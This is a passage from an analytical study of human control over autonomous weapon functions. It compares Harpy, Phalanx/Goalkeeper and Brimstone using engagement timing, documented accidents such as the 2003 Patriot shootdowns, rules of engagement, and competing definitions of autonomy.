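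Being out of the loop is a description of the crew's role, and Scharre and Horowitz leave open whether such a role is acceptable. A companion paper, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposes three components of meaningful control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
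- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

A careful Harpy crew could arguably meet all three, since none explicitly requires anyone to watch the strike. But it would be wrong to cite them as an endorsement of Harpy. In a statement for the April 2015 talks in Geneva, CNAS (2015) said that these concepts describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and it took no position on whether states should adopt them.

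The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scholars, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the attack with time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping it quickly. The original Harpy meets none of these requirements. Scharre objects that the standard, applied strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. That is a good argument against the wording but a weak defense of Harpy. A catapult's stone lands within seconds of the decision to release it, and Scharre himself treats Harpy as a rare exception among existing weapons because the machine selects the target.

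Scharre also doubts that armed forces want many weapons like this. The United States withdrew its wide-area Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the 1990s, and naval officers told him, anecdotally, that nobody had ever properly understood how to use it. A ship needed some idea of where the enemy was before it could aim the missile at an area, and if it knew the exact location, an ordinary homing missile would do. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Germany, Britain and the United States worked on loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, but cancelled them before they entered service. Controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, alongside cost and technical trouble. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. This is some evidence that professionals saw a control problem, though it is hard to separate from the budget problems.

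Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended several case studies to diplomats, including one on loitering weapons that would cover how complex the area is, how long the weapon loiters and what role people have during that time. These factors can vary from one use to the next, so the same Harpy could rate well in one scenario and badly in another.

Bode and Watts distinguish Harpy from most loitering munitions, which are supposed to strike only when a person authorises it, so their general finding of reduced human control doesn't measure how much control a Harpy crew has. But they also ask states to keep direct human assessment of each target in real time, which the original Harpy can't provide. They also want states to keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature. Harpy could meet both conditions,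 so a government that adopted only those two could keep it in service.

In a guest post on an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts add that longer flights over wider areas put more time and distance between a person's judgement and the use of force. This is their view, not the ICRC's. The ICRC's 2021 position sets conditions for autonomous weapons in general. A Harpy aimed at military radars satisfies the condition on targets, and a cautious crew could satisfy those on area, duration and situation. The ICRC also calls for effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time, which the version without a link does not adequately provide.

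PAX is the easiest of the assessors to misquote, because its ranking of IAI as a company of "high concern" is a judgement on the company's openness and policy. Slijper's report describes Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy, but he states that it draws no conclusions from the perceived levels of autonomy and human control in the products. The report ranked 30 of the 50 arms producers in the survey, including IAI, as being of "high concern" because they worked on relevant technology, had no apparent policy on human control and did not give a meaningful answer to PAX's questions.

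### Can a narrow target profile replace supervision?

The best defence of Harpy is that a supervisor would have little to do. Supervisors are there to stop a weapon from hitting the wrong target, and if a weapon can recognise only air-defence radars, it should rarely be about to do so. Boulanin and colleagues allow for something like this with their exception for weapons used against objects under tight limits.

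Harpy's information about its target is also current, because a matching signal shows that a radar is operating now. If the radar shuts down, the attack stops. A commander who relied on a photograph taken three hours earlier could hit a site that the crew has since left, and where a family may have moved in.

Other weapons also have long delays between launch and impact. Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles fly for several hours, and that the people who launch them may have no detailed, current view of the target when the missiles hit. Those people decide whether to launch based on what the target is and how likely civilians are to be near it. If that is acceptable for a cruise missile, a defender of Harpy can ask why a shorter flight against a military radar should need a supervisor. Requiring one would also make Harpy harder to use where the enemy is jamming communications,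 which is where it is most useful.

This argument largely succeeds on the identity of the target, but it is much weaker on the target's surroundings. The planner of a cruise missile strike chooses one building and can study the street it stands in, whereas Harpy's crew chooses an area and the enemy decides where in it the radar will stand. Many air-defence radars are on vehicles. If the enemy parks one beside a clinic and switches it on, the signal is the same as it would be in an empty field, so a better target profile would not help. International humanitarian law requires the attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack, which a commander can't do for a place nobody has identified yet.

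A narrow profile doesn't identify the radar's owner either. Two armies may use the same model, or a neutral neighbour may have one close to the border. Keeping the search area well away from friendly and neutral radars would solve this, but that depends on the crew's planning, not the seeker. Simple automation can go wrong in such cases. Scharre points to two incidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system, which most people would call merely automated, shot down friendly aircraft. He thinks a major factor was that people didn't fully understand the system.

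So a narrow target profile can replace a supervisor who would only confirm that the target is a radar, but not one who would notice the clinic. The crew has to make up for that by choosing an area with nothing like a clinic in it and a search short enough that nothing civilian is likely to arrive. The original Harpy then seems to be under enough human control, unless one agrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini that full autonomy after activation always rules that out. It isn't under enough control if it searches a populated region for several hours, even if every radar it could hit is a lawful target.

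### The combat record

There is little evidence of how armed forces have used Harpy. Watts and Bode, whose sources run to January 2023, record no combat use. Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC's 2021 position, say it is unclear whether anyone has fielded systems like Harpy in an autonomous mode. Armed forces don't always announce which munition destroyed a radar, so the lack of a record doesn't prove nobody has used it.

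The documented cases involve Harop, which Azerbaijan's forces used against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen list six military targets, including artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian defence spokesman said the attack on the bus killed seven people. Azerbaijan destroyed air defence systems with Harop in the 2020 war, and an adviser to the Azerbaijani government called the weapon very effective.

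Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop in 2016. If so, someone saw the bus on a screen and chose to hit it. The original Harpy could not have selected the bus, because a bus doesn't transmit radar signals. The case therefore shows what an operator did with a camera and a link, but not how well a signal list and a search area work without them. The attacks on air defences in 2020 are closer to the job Harpy was built for, but a destroyed radar looks much the same whether an operator or a seeker selected it.

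Slijper concedes that some of the systems in the PAX report had been in use for years without major legal or ethical issues, and Harpy may well be one of them. But an army can keep a munition in its inventory for twenty years without launching it, and those years are not evidence that its autonomous attacks are safe.

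## Are Phalanx and Goalkeeper under human control when they fire automatically?

The crew of a Phalanx or Goalkeeper can watch an attack develop and stop the gun even while it is firing. This gives them more control than a Harpy crew, which may make its last decision hours before the strike, but how much more depends on what a person can do in a few seconds.

Navies wanted guns like these after 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles. Phalanx entered service in 1980. Bode and Watts cite figures of over 850 Phalanx guns built for more than twenty states by 2017, and 63 for Goalkeeper.

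### How an engagement works

Phalanx puts two radars, a computer and a 20 mm rotary gun on a single mount. Goalkeeper has a 30 mm gun and follows much the same sequence. In automatic mode, a Phalanx engagement has five steps:

1. **Search.** One radar scans the sky around the ship for moving objects.
2. **Track.** The other radar follows an object and measures its distance, speed and direction.
3. **Threat test.** The computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed falls within set limits and whether its course could bring it into the ship.
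4. **Fire.** If the object passes the test and comes within range, the gun opens fire without waiting for approval.
5. **Correct.** The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them.

The threat test uses only movement, so Phalanx does not itself tell friend from foe. Many air defences send an approaching aircraft a coded radio query and treat the right reply as a sign that it is friendly, but Phalanx has no such check of its own. A friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship can therefore fit the target profile as well as a missile does. Somebody on the ship has to know that the jet is friendly and either keep the gun from firing or keep the pilot away.

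In manual mode, the machine carries out the first three steps and then waits for an operator to order it to fire. In automatic mode, the operator can still return the gun to manual, tell it to hold fire, or stop a burst that has begun, but has no time to work out why the computer has classed an object as a threat.

Officials do not always say which mode they mean. In a 2014 written answer quoted by Bode and Watts, Lord Astor told the House of Lords that people acquire all targets in British operations except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and that even with those, a person has to authorise the release of the weapon. The claim about authorisation is true in manual mode, but in automatic mode it is true only if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising whatever it later fires at.

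### Five to seven seconds

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying at about 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the gun first engages it at a distance of 1.5 to 2 km. The missile would reach the ship in:

1,500 m ÷ 300 m/s = 5 seconds

2,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 6.7 seconds

The useful time is shorter, because wreckage from a missile hit very close to the ship can still strike it. If the gun has to destroy the missile at least 500 m away, it has between 3.3 and 5 seconds to do so.

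Bode and Watts report a response time of around six seconds for Goalkeeper and similar systems, which covers an earlier period, from detection to engagement. An operator who notices the object as soon as the radar does would have both periods, or roughly 11 to 13 seconds, before impact. Warning from the ship's other radars could give the operator more time.

The time also depends on what is approaching. The speeds below are round figures chosen for illustration.

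| Object | Speed | Time from 1.5 km | Time from 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 700 m/s | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 5 s | 6.7 s |
| Fast jet | 250 m/s | 6 s | 8 s |
| Airliner coming in to land | 75 m/s | 20 s | 26.7 s |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 30 s | 40 s |

An operator would have the most time to stop the gun from firing at an airliner, if the gun classed something that slow as a threat. A friendly jet is a harder case because it flies almost as fast as a missile and may be heading for the ship for an innocent reason.

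An alert person can press a button in less than a second, but identifying an unknown object takes much longer. In the time available, the right to stop the gun therefore gives some control to an operator who already knows that a friendly helicopter is returning from that direction, but very little to one who has to work this out from a symbol on a screen.

An operator who is in doubt also has good reason not to use the veto. If the operator stops the gun by mistake, a missile could sink the ship, so a crew that has switched to automatic because it expects missiles will tend to let the gun fire.

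### A warship at sea and a base near a town

The US Army adapted Phalanx to defend bases on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and deployed it in Iraq. The gun is much the same as the one on ships, but its surroundings are very different. The table applies the five tests to automatic fire at sea and on land.

| Test | Warship in open water | Land base near a town |
|---|---|---|
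| Choice of target | Mostly passes: few things there fly fast at a warship, but a friendly aircraft might | Mostly passes: shells and rockets are distinctive, but aircraft also use the airspace |
| Knowledge of the setting | Passes if the crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft | Doubtful: the crew can't know who is under the line of fire |
| Limits of time and area | Passes if the crew uses automatic mode briefly and keeps other ships clear | Doubtful: shells and debris may come down on the town |
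| Ability to supervise and stop | Weak: a few seconds | Weak: a few seconds, perhaps more with early warning |
| Predictability and responsibility | Mostly passes: fixed rules and a commander who owns the decision | Harder: the effects depend on where everything falls |

The choice of target and the supervision hardly change on land. Choosing a target may even be easier there, since few other objects follow the same curve as a mortar round. The answers on the setting and the area change most, because a shell that misses at sea usually falls into the water, while one that misses near a town falls where people live.

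For this reason, the land-based gun uses shells that destroy themselves in the air. A British doctrine publication quoted by Bode and Watts mentions these shells and describes the automatic mode as working within "very limited parameters". The shells reduce the danger but don't remove it. Phalanx can fire up to 75 rounds a second, so a two-second burst can put 150 shells into the air. If we assume that one in a hundred fails to destroy itself, one or two live shells would reach the ground after each burst. A commander near a town would need to know the real failure rate before switching to automatic.

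A base commander can still have a good case for doing so. If a rocket is about to hit a crowded barracks, the expected harm from falling shells may be much smaller than the harm from the rocket. That judgement depends on the particular place, and the commander has to make it before the attack because nobody can make it in five seconds.

Some settings at sea resemble the town. In a narrow strait with airliners overhead and merchant ships close by, the crew knows less about what might cross the gun's path. Later versions of Phalanx can also engage small boats, which may be carrying fishermen.

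### Do the assessors think the operator is in control?

Boulanin and Verbruggen did not judge whether either gun is under human control, but they report that the person supervising such a defence can always abort an attack. Crews use the automatic mode because people would be too slow, so the option to abort offers little reassurance. An incoming attack that leaves too little time for a person to approve a shot leaves hardly any more time to find a reason to forbid one.

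Human Rights Watch made a similar point in its 2012 report. It said that the human role in such systems, if there is one, is to accept or override the computer's plan within seconds, and it called for more research on these systems. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, wrote in a 2020 document quoted by Bode and Watts that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It gave three reasons: the weapons work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a person has an opportunity to override them.

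The first two reasons are good for a ship in open water, though a gun that can shoot down a missile can also shoot down a crewed aircraft. The third is weaker because it leaves out how long the opportunity lasts.

The two Dutch advisory bodies whose 2015 definition the Dutch government adopted looked for human control in what they called the wider loop, which includes planning and the decision to deploy a weapon as well as the moment of firing. On that approach, a crew exercises control by making an informed decision to switch Goalkeeper to automatic, and the power to order a ceasefire is an extra safeguard.

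Bode and Watts disagree, since they give most weight to the moment of firing. Their case against the operator's present role runs as follows:

- Automation turns the operator from someone who does the job into someone who watches a machine do it.
- Watching is harder than it looks, because there is too little to do for long periods and suddenly too much when an attack comes.
- People who no longer do a task themselves lose the understanding they need to judge whether the machine is doing it well.
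- The operator therefore has very little to do, but has to do it under conditions in which hardly anyone could succeed. If something goes wrong, the operator often takes the blame for faults in the design.

They add that governments have come to treat this role as normal without ever debating it in public. According to one report they cite, a recent Goalkeeper upgrade detects targets and switches between them faster, partly because of new algorithms. The added speed helps defend the ship but makes it harder for a person to keep up.

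The argument is convincing about the operator's veto but less so about Phalanx or Goalkeeper as a whole, because its detailed cases concern longer-range missile systems (Aegis, Patriot and the Russian-made Buk and Tor). Those systems can hit an uninvolved aircraft many kilometres away, whereas a close-in gun fires only at nearby objects that are approaching.

### Is control exercised at the switch?

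Work (2021), a former American deputy secretary of defense, takes the opposite view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He proposes that once a person has started a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, a weapon may complete it without further human oversight. He argues that human judgement is sufficient if the machine's choice of target is directly tied to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision after that decision is optional and depends on the circumstances.

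Work's main argument is practical. He describes an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He fears that a general rule requiring live supervision would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which need no supervisor and kill more bystanders. He also thinks better automation might have prevented the Vincennes disaster, which he attributes to overloaded commanders.

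In Work's view, switching on a weapon counts as control only if whoever authorises or operates it has enough information about how it performs, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. A captain who turns on Phalanx without knowing that a friendly aircraft is due would fail this condition.

The attack on the frigate USS Stark supports his emphasis on the earlier decision. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for some time, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The ship had a Phalanx, but it was on standby. The crew's choice of that mode, made before the missiles arrived, was the decision that mattered most.

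The difficulty with Work's principle is that switching on a defensive gun may not be a decision to attack anything. A captain who turns on the gun to stop an incoming missile makes a deliberate decision about a particular attack, but one who turns it on at the start of a long watch in case something happens only gives it standing permission to fire at whatever passes the threat test. Bode and Watts note a related concern, which they credit to the researcher Maya Brehm, that the longer a system stays on and the more targets it can engage before anyone intervenes, the more the situation may have changed since a person last considered it.

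American law leaves the same question open. Since 1987 it has required an affirmative human decision before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force, but according to Bode and Watts, nobody has defined what counts as one. They quote John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent years working on Patriot for the US Army, as saying that in practice the rule can mean little more than having a "warm body" at the controls.

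### Phalanx accidents

Four accidents with Phalanx are well documented. All but one happened during exercises.

- In February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim hit a target drone at close range. Wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, killing a civilian instructor.
- In October 1989 USS El Paso hit a target drone, and its Phalanx engaged the drone again as it fell. Shells struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.
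- In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of thin strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri.
- In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for the exercise. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that a ship's officer had given the order to fire too early.

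The El Paso and Jarrett cases count against the veto. Both guns fired at something a person would have recognised as harmless with enough time, and nobody stopped them soon enough. In the Yūgiri case, a person gave the order to fire, so human decision-making did not provide protection. On the Antrim, the gun hit its intended target.

Better decisions beforehand could probably have prevented most of this. El Paso's captain could have kept other ships out of the line of fire, and the Yūgiri's officer could have waited until the towing aircraft was clear. That supports Work's view of where control is most effective, but it doesn't show that crews usually make those decisions well. The four cases are also little help in estimating how often Phalanx goes wrong, because nobody has published how many times crews have fired it or left it on automatic without incident.

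### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a much larger system than Phalanx and fires missiles instead of a gun, but its failures in the invasion of Iraq are the best evidence of what operators do when a machine wrongly reports a threat. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. Bode and Watts date this to 24 March, though the British accident file they cite is labelled 22 March. A battery later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy and fired on it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

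The two shootings made up 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 per cent, which the US Army called unacceptable.

In the Tornado case, Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an identification query, got no reply and launched. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile worldwide, when they could have been limited to those Iraq was likely to have. The causes it listed also included the crew's training, the firing rules, the battery's isolation from other units and the state of the Tornado's identification equipment.

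The crew had about a minute to decide, roughly ten times as long as the gun crew had in the example above, and still accepted the computer's mistake. The officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. The army had taught its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and it had cut their training after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 war. It also knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but did not make this clear to its operators.

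This strongly supports Bode and Watts. If people who have a minute and a duty to decide follow the machine, a gun crew that has six seconds and can only veto is unlikely to do better. Bode and Watts say that American forces ran Patriot in automatic mode in both wars with Iraq, but in the Tornado case a crew launched the missile. The case is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust than of a machine acting too fast for anyone to intervene.

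It also gives some support to Work, since most of the causes were decisions people had made before the Tornado appeared, such as setting the classification criteria too broadly and putting an inexperienced officer in charge.

Since then, the army has required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before they fire. According to Hawley, this stronger human check took Patriot "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, because there wasn't enough time to ask. A similar rule for a close-in gun would make it useless against the missiles it was built to stop.

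### In the Red Sea

From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Warships shot most of them down at a distance with missiles. American officials told CNN that on 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in 5.4 seconds.

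The incident shows that the example of a few seconds is realistic and that the gun can work when the outer defences fail. It is weaker evidence about human control, because the officials' account does not establish whether the gun was in automatic mode or what its operator did. A fast attack on a warship in a known danger area is also the easiest case for automatic fire.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 operating from the aircraft carrier the cruiser was escorting. Both aviators survived. The cruiser's crew had decided to fire, and used a missile rather than the ship's Phalanx. Friendly jets regularly fly towards a carrier group to land, so a gun that selects targets by movement alone could also shoot one down unless its crew prevents it from firing.

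### What twenty defence and industry staff said

For *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), Spayne, Lacey and colleagues interviewed 20 people from Britain's Ministry of Defence and industry about how to assure the safety of autonomous systems. The lead author is a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and the navy funded the research. Most interviewees knew systems such as Phalanx in detail, but the researchers judged that they confused automated functions with autonomy.

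That finding depends on the paper's definition, which reserves autonomy for systems that use artificial intelligence to make complex decisions. Calling Phalanx autonomous is a mistake under that definition but correct under the American directive. Using the wrong label also doesn't prove that a person can't operate the gun. Bode and Watts want operators to understand how a system works and where it is weak, and an engineer may know both whether or not they call it autonomous.

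The people interviewed also agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, so that a crew can turn it up or down as the situation changes. Spayne and colleagues connect this to the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, which links performance to how alert a person is. An operator has to be alert to know when to turn the autonomy down. The interviews recorded what staff thought desirable, and did not test whether a Phalanx crew can make these adjustments under attack.

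The paper's description of how warships organise their crews suggests when human control would be most realistic. At action stations, every position is staffed and the crew expects an attack at any moment, so ships stay in this state only for short periods. On defence watches, an attack is possible but not imminent, and half the crew is resting. A captain who switches the gun to automatic at action stations, with friendly aircraft accounted for and other ships clear, has decided to meet a particular threat and knows what the gun might hit. That seems to be enough human control for a last defence against missiles, even if the operator's veto adds little. It is not enough when the captain leaves the gun on automatic through days of defence watches in a busy strait, relying on old information and a tired operator.

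## Who selects the target of a fire-and-forget Brimstone?

A pilot can let Brimstone select its own target, much as a Phalanx crew in automatic mode lets the gun select among incoming objects, or can choose one vehicle and have someone keep a laser on it until the missile hits. The missile's ability to select a target came first. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, traces Brimstone to a Cold War search for a replacement for the BL755 cluster bomb. The Royal Air Force (RAF) expected to face far more Soviet tanks than it had aircraft, and air defences that would shoot down any pilot who stayed close. It wanted missiles that a fast jet could launch several at a time before turning away. Brimstone entered service on 31 March 2005, long after the Soviet army had ceased to exist.

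### How the missile finds a vehicle

Before launch, the crew enters a target position and an attack mode. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron's weapons leader, lists three more settings: the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching, and destroys itself if it has found nothing.

After launch, the missile flies on autopilot before its radar seeker starts searching. This delay is a safety measure that lets the missile pass over friendly troops without attacking them. The crew can also limit the search to a box on the ground, so that the missile rejects anything outside it.

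The seeker begins to scan at the start point. It works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.2 mm, which is short enough to give a fairly detailed picture from an antenna that fits in the nose of a missile. The radar scans a strip of ground across the flight path, and the strip moves forward with the missile, a method Mulholland calls a "push-broom". The computer compares each return with stored signatures of military vehicles. If a return matches, the missile tracks that object and steers into it; otherwise it keeps searching.

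The stored signatures make up the target profile, which is narrow for a weapon of this age. The RAF says the missile rejects cars, buses and buildings. But a signature describes only a kind of vehicle, not whose it is or what it is doing. An armoured ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, and a tank whose crew is trying to surrender looks the same on radar as one about to fire.

Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's evaluation trials. Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31 for tests in California in October 2005. Both are good results, but they measure how often the missile hit a target on a range, not how often it would have avoided hitting a bus on a crowded road.

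### One missile, three kinds of control

The missile database of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two ways to launch the original Brimstone. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target with the aircraft's sighting system before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, the target is beyond the pilot's line of sight, and the missile searches a "kill box" for vehicles to attack.

A later version, Dual Mode Brimstone, added a laser seeker. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes on the reflected light. MBDA (2018), the manufacturer, recommends the laser alone for stationary objects that show up poorly on radar, and laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The company still offers the fire-and-forget mode, in which several missiles attack at once.

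The results on the five tests differ from one column of this table to the next, although the missile may be the same one.

| Test | Pilot designates a vehicle, radar guides | Missile searches an area the pilot can't see | Laser guides to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Mostly passes: a person chose the vehicle, but the radar has to find it again and might take a similar one beside it | Depends: a person chose the area and the kind of vehicle | Passes: a person chose the object and marks it throughout |
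| Knowledge of the setting | Passes if the pilot had a clear view at launch | Depends on how old and how complete other people's reports are | Passes if whoever holds the laser can see the surroundings |
| Limits of time and area | Passes: a short flight to a known point | Mostly passes: a short flight and a box, if the crew draws it tightly | Passes: a short flight to one spot |
| Ability to supervise and stop | Fails after launch | Fails after launch | Mostly passes: a person watches and can try to move the laser spot away |
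| Predictability and responsibility | Mostly passes: the crew can name the intended vehicle | Harder: the crew owns the decision but can't say which vehicle it will hit | Passes: the crew and the laser operator can both account for the choice |

Brimstone fails on supervision because of its design. In 2006 Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements, so the original missile had none, and nobody could call it back after launch.

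The time limit is much tighter than Harpy's. Brimstone's top speed is Mach 1.8, or about 600 metres per second near the ground. CSIS gives the first two versions a range of 8 to 20 km, although the true figure is secret:

8,000 m ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 13 seconds

20,000 m ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 33 seconds

Real flights take somewhat longer because the missile doesn't hold its top speed all the way. A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers about 370 metres in 33 seconds, compared with 108 km during Harpy's 2.7 hours. So little changes during Brimstone's flight that a supervisor would see almost nothing new. Human control therefore depends on how much the crew knew when it fired, and in the area search the crew may have known only what somebody else had reported.

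Laser guidance scores best in the table, but when laser and radar work together, the radar may take over for the last part of the flight. CSIS describes a 2013 test of the next version, Brimstone 2, in which the missile acquired a vehicle moving at 70 mph by laser and then switched to radar. After such a switch, moving the laser spot away might no longer save the vehicle. Laser guidance also widens the choice of targets. An RAF officer who flew the first operational sortie with the dual-mode missile, in December 2008, praised its ability to engage people and buildings as well as vehicles. As with Harop's cameras, letting a person choose the target removed the protection that a narrow target profile had given to everything outside it.

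### Rules of engagement in Afghanistan

Britain added the laser because its forces could hardly use the original missile in the wars they were fighting. According to *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (Marsh 2014), the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the orders on when and how troops may use force, required a person to monitor the engagement until the missile hit. The original missile didn't meet that requirement because the crew could neither guide nor recall it.

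The insurgents also had few armoured vehicles, so a Brimstone that looks only for tanks would have been of little use even if the rules had allowed it. Think Defence says that British aircrews in Iraq and Afghanistan needed a small guided weapon that worked against buildings and other unarmoured targets. The American Maverick missile was available, but its warhead was very large.

The Ministry of Defence issued a development contract in August 2007, and the new version entered service in December 2008. The ministry put the extra development cost at about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original. MBDA's predecessor had suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, so the technology hadn't caused the delay.

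The crew selects the guidance mode in the cockpit, so the area search remained available after the conversion. It was kept out of use by rules, which can change from one operation to the next. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), a trade magazine article, describes the same arrangement over Syria and Iraq. Crews had to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, so they could use only the laser mode, in which a person is in control from target selection to impact. British forces used 230 Brimstones there between November 2014 and September 2016. If the article is right about the rules, those strikes were well supervised and provide very little evidence of how well the missile's unsupervised mode works.

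### Marsh's argument

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 with the aim of banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Nicholas Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued a year later that the RAF already had one. He collected three definitions that campaigners and their allies were using:

- Noel Sharkey's covers a machine that works in an open and unstructured environment and uses its sensors to move, select targets and fire, all without human supervision.
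- Human Rights Watch's covers a robot that selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction.
- Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote of weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Marsh then compared these definitions with an RAF handbook, which describes Brimstone as a "fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon" and explains how it searches for a matching signature. He concluded that Brimstone crosses the threshold in all three definitions.

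The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note was more guarded. It reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's intent, and said that Brimstone "probably" achieves a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments. The handbook and the note can both be right if the handbook meant only that the missile needs no help after launch. But a reader would reasonably conclude from the handbook that Britain had an autonomous weapon, and from the note that it had at most a partly autonomous one.

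Marsh's conclusion holds better under some definitions than others. Heyns's wording fits the area search closely, because nobody intervenes after launch and the missile picks the vehicle. Human Rights Watch's wording fits less well, since a crew that enters a position, a search area and an attack mode has surely given some input. Sharkey's wording requires an open and unstructured environment, but Unmanned Systems Technology points out that Brimstone was intended for a front line where almost everything ahead of the aircraft would be hostile, a far simpler setting than a public road is for a self-driving car. One could reply that a real battlefield is never as tidy as the plan, and I think Marsh would win that argument.

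Marsh's argument is also about what the missile can do. It holds when the missile searches an area for targets, is weaker when a pilot has designated a vehicle, and doesn't hold when a laser guides the missile to impact. He describes the laser version and why Britain bought it, but classifies the weapon as a whole.

Marsh argued that it is easy for campaigners to say armies don't need a weapon nobody has built, but much harder to persuade a government to give up a missile its air force is using, such as Brimstone. He also named two anti-ship missiles, the Norwegian Joint Strike Missile and the French Exocet, that their makers advertise as able to recognise or select targets. The campaign would have to show that such missiles aren't essential or write an exception for them, which he thought would be a difficult decision.

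SIPRI's count of weapons that can attack by themselves leaves out guided munitions such as Brimstone, so it is not evidence for or against Marsh's view.

### Choosing a vehicle or choosing a group

The obvious reply to Marsh is that a pilot who knows a column of enemy tanks is on a certain road, and fires six missiles at it, has selected the column as the target. The missiles only determine which of them hits which vehicle. Gunners who shell a column don't assign a shell to each tank either, and nobody says that the shells selected the targets. The American directive and the Geneva text both accept this reasoning.

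The reply works only under a condition, which one can state exactly. Let G be the set of vehicles that people have identified and decided to attack. Let P be the set of objects that match the missile's signatures and are inside its search area while it is searching. People have selected the target if

P ⊆ G

which means that everything the missile could strike is something they had already chosen. It then doesn't matter much which vehicle each missile takes. If P contains anything outside G, such as an ambulance on a tank hull or a friendly patrol that has taken a wrong turn, the missile may strike something that nobody chose.

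A shell lands near the place where the gunner aimed it, whatever is there, while a fire-and-forget Brimstone steers towards an object that matches its target profile anywhere in its search area. Brimstone is therefore safer than a shell for a bus near the enemy tanks, but more dangerous for a friendly tank at the edge of the search area.

The crew can meet the condition by drawing the box tightly, but that takes recent information. Suppose somebody saw the column a minute ago and it can move at 40 km/h in any direction. It is now within 0.67 km of where it was, an area of about 1.4 square km. If the report is ten minutes old, the distance is 6.7 km and the area about 140 square km. To be sure that the column is still inside, the crew would then need a box a hundred times as large, which leaves much more room for vehicles that don't belong to the column.

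The method worked under favourable conditions in a trial at sea. MBDA, quoted by Think Defence, says that a salvo of radar-guided Brimstones fired at small boats destroyed three vessels inside a kill box and left neutral vessels nearby undamaged. The people who drew the box had decided which boats were at risk. They also knew where every boat was, which a crew in a war often doesn't know.

### The salvo near Sebha

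On 15 September 2011, RAF Tornados flew to Sebha, a town in the Libyan desert, after reports that Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. The Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) says that NATO had located a "large concentration" of armoured vehicles. The crews fired "some two-dozen" Brimstones under radar guidance, the first such salvo in combat. Until then, crews in Libya and Afghanistan had fired the missile singly, under laser guidance. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning, and the ministry thought the missiles had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others.

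Marsh cites the attack as proof that the RAF had used the missile's ability to select targets. He says 24 missiles were fired at a convoy of vehicles. An account quoted by Think Defence says two Tornados fired 22 missiles, including 12 in one salvo from a single aircraft. The difference between a convoy and a concentration may matter more than the difference of two missiles. A convoy has a first and a last vehicle, so it is fairly clear which vehicles belong to it, but this can be less clear for a concentration.

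How did each missile get its vehicle? Mulholland's briefing describes two attack modes that would suit such a target:

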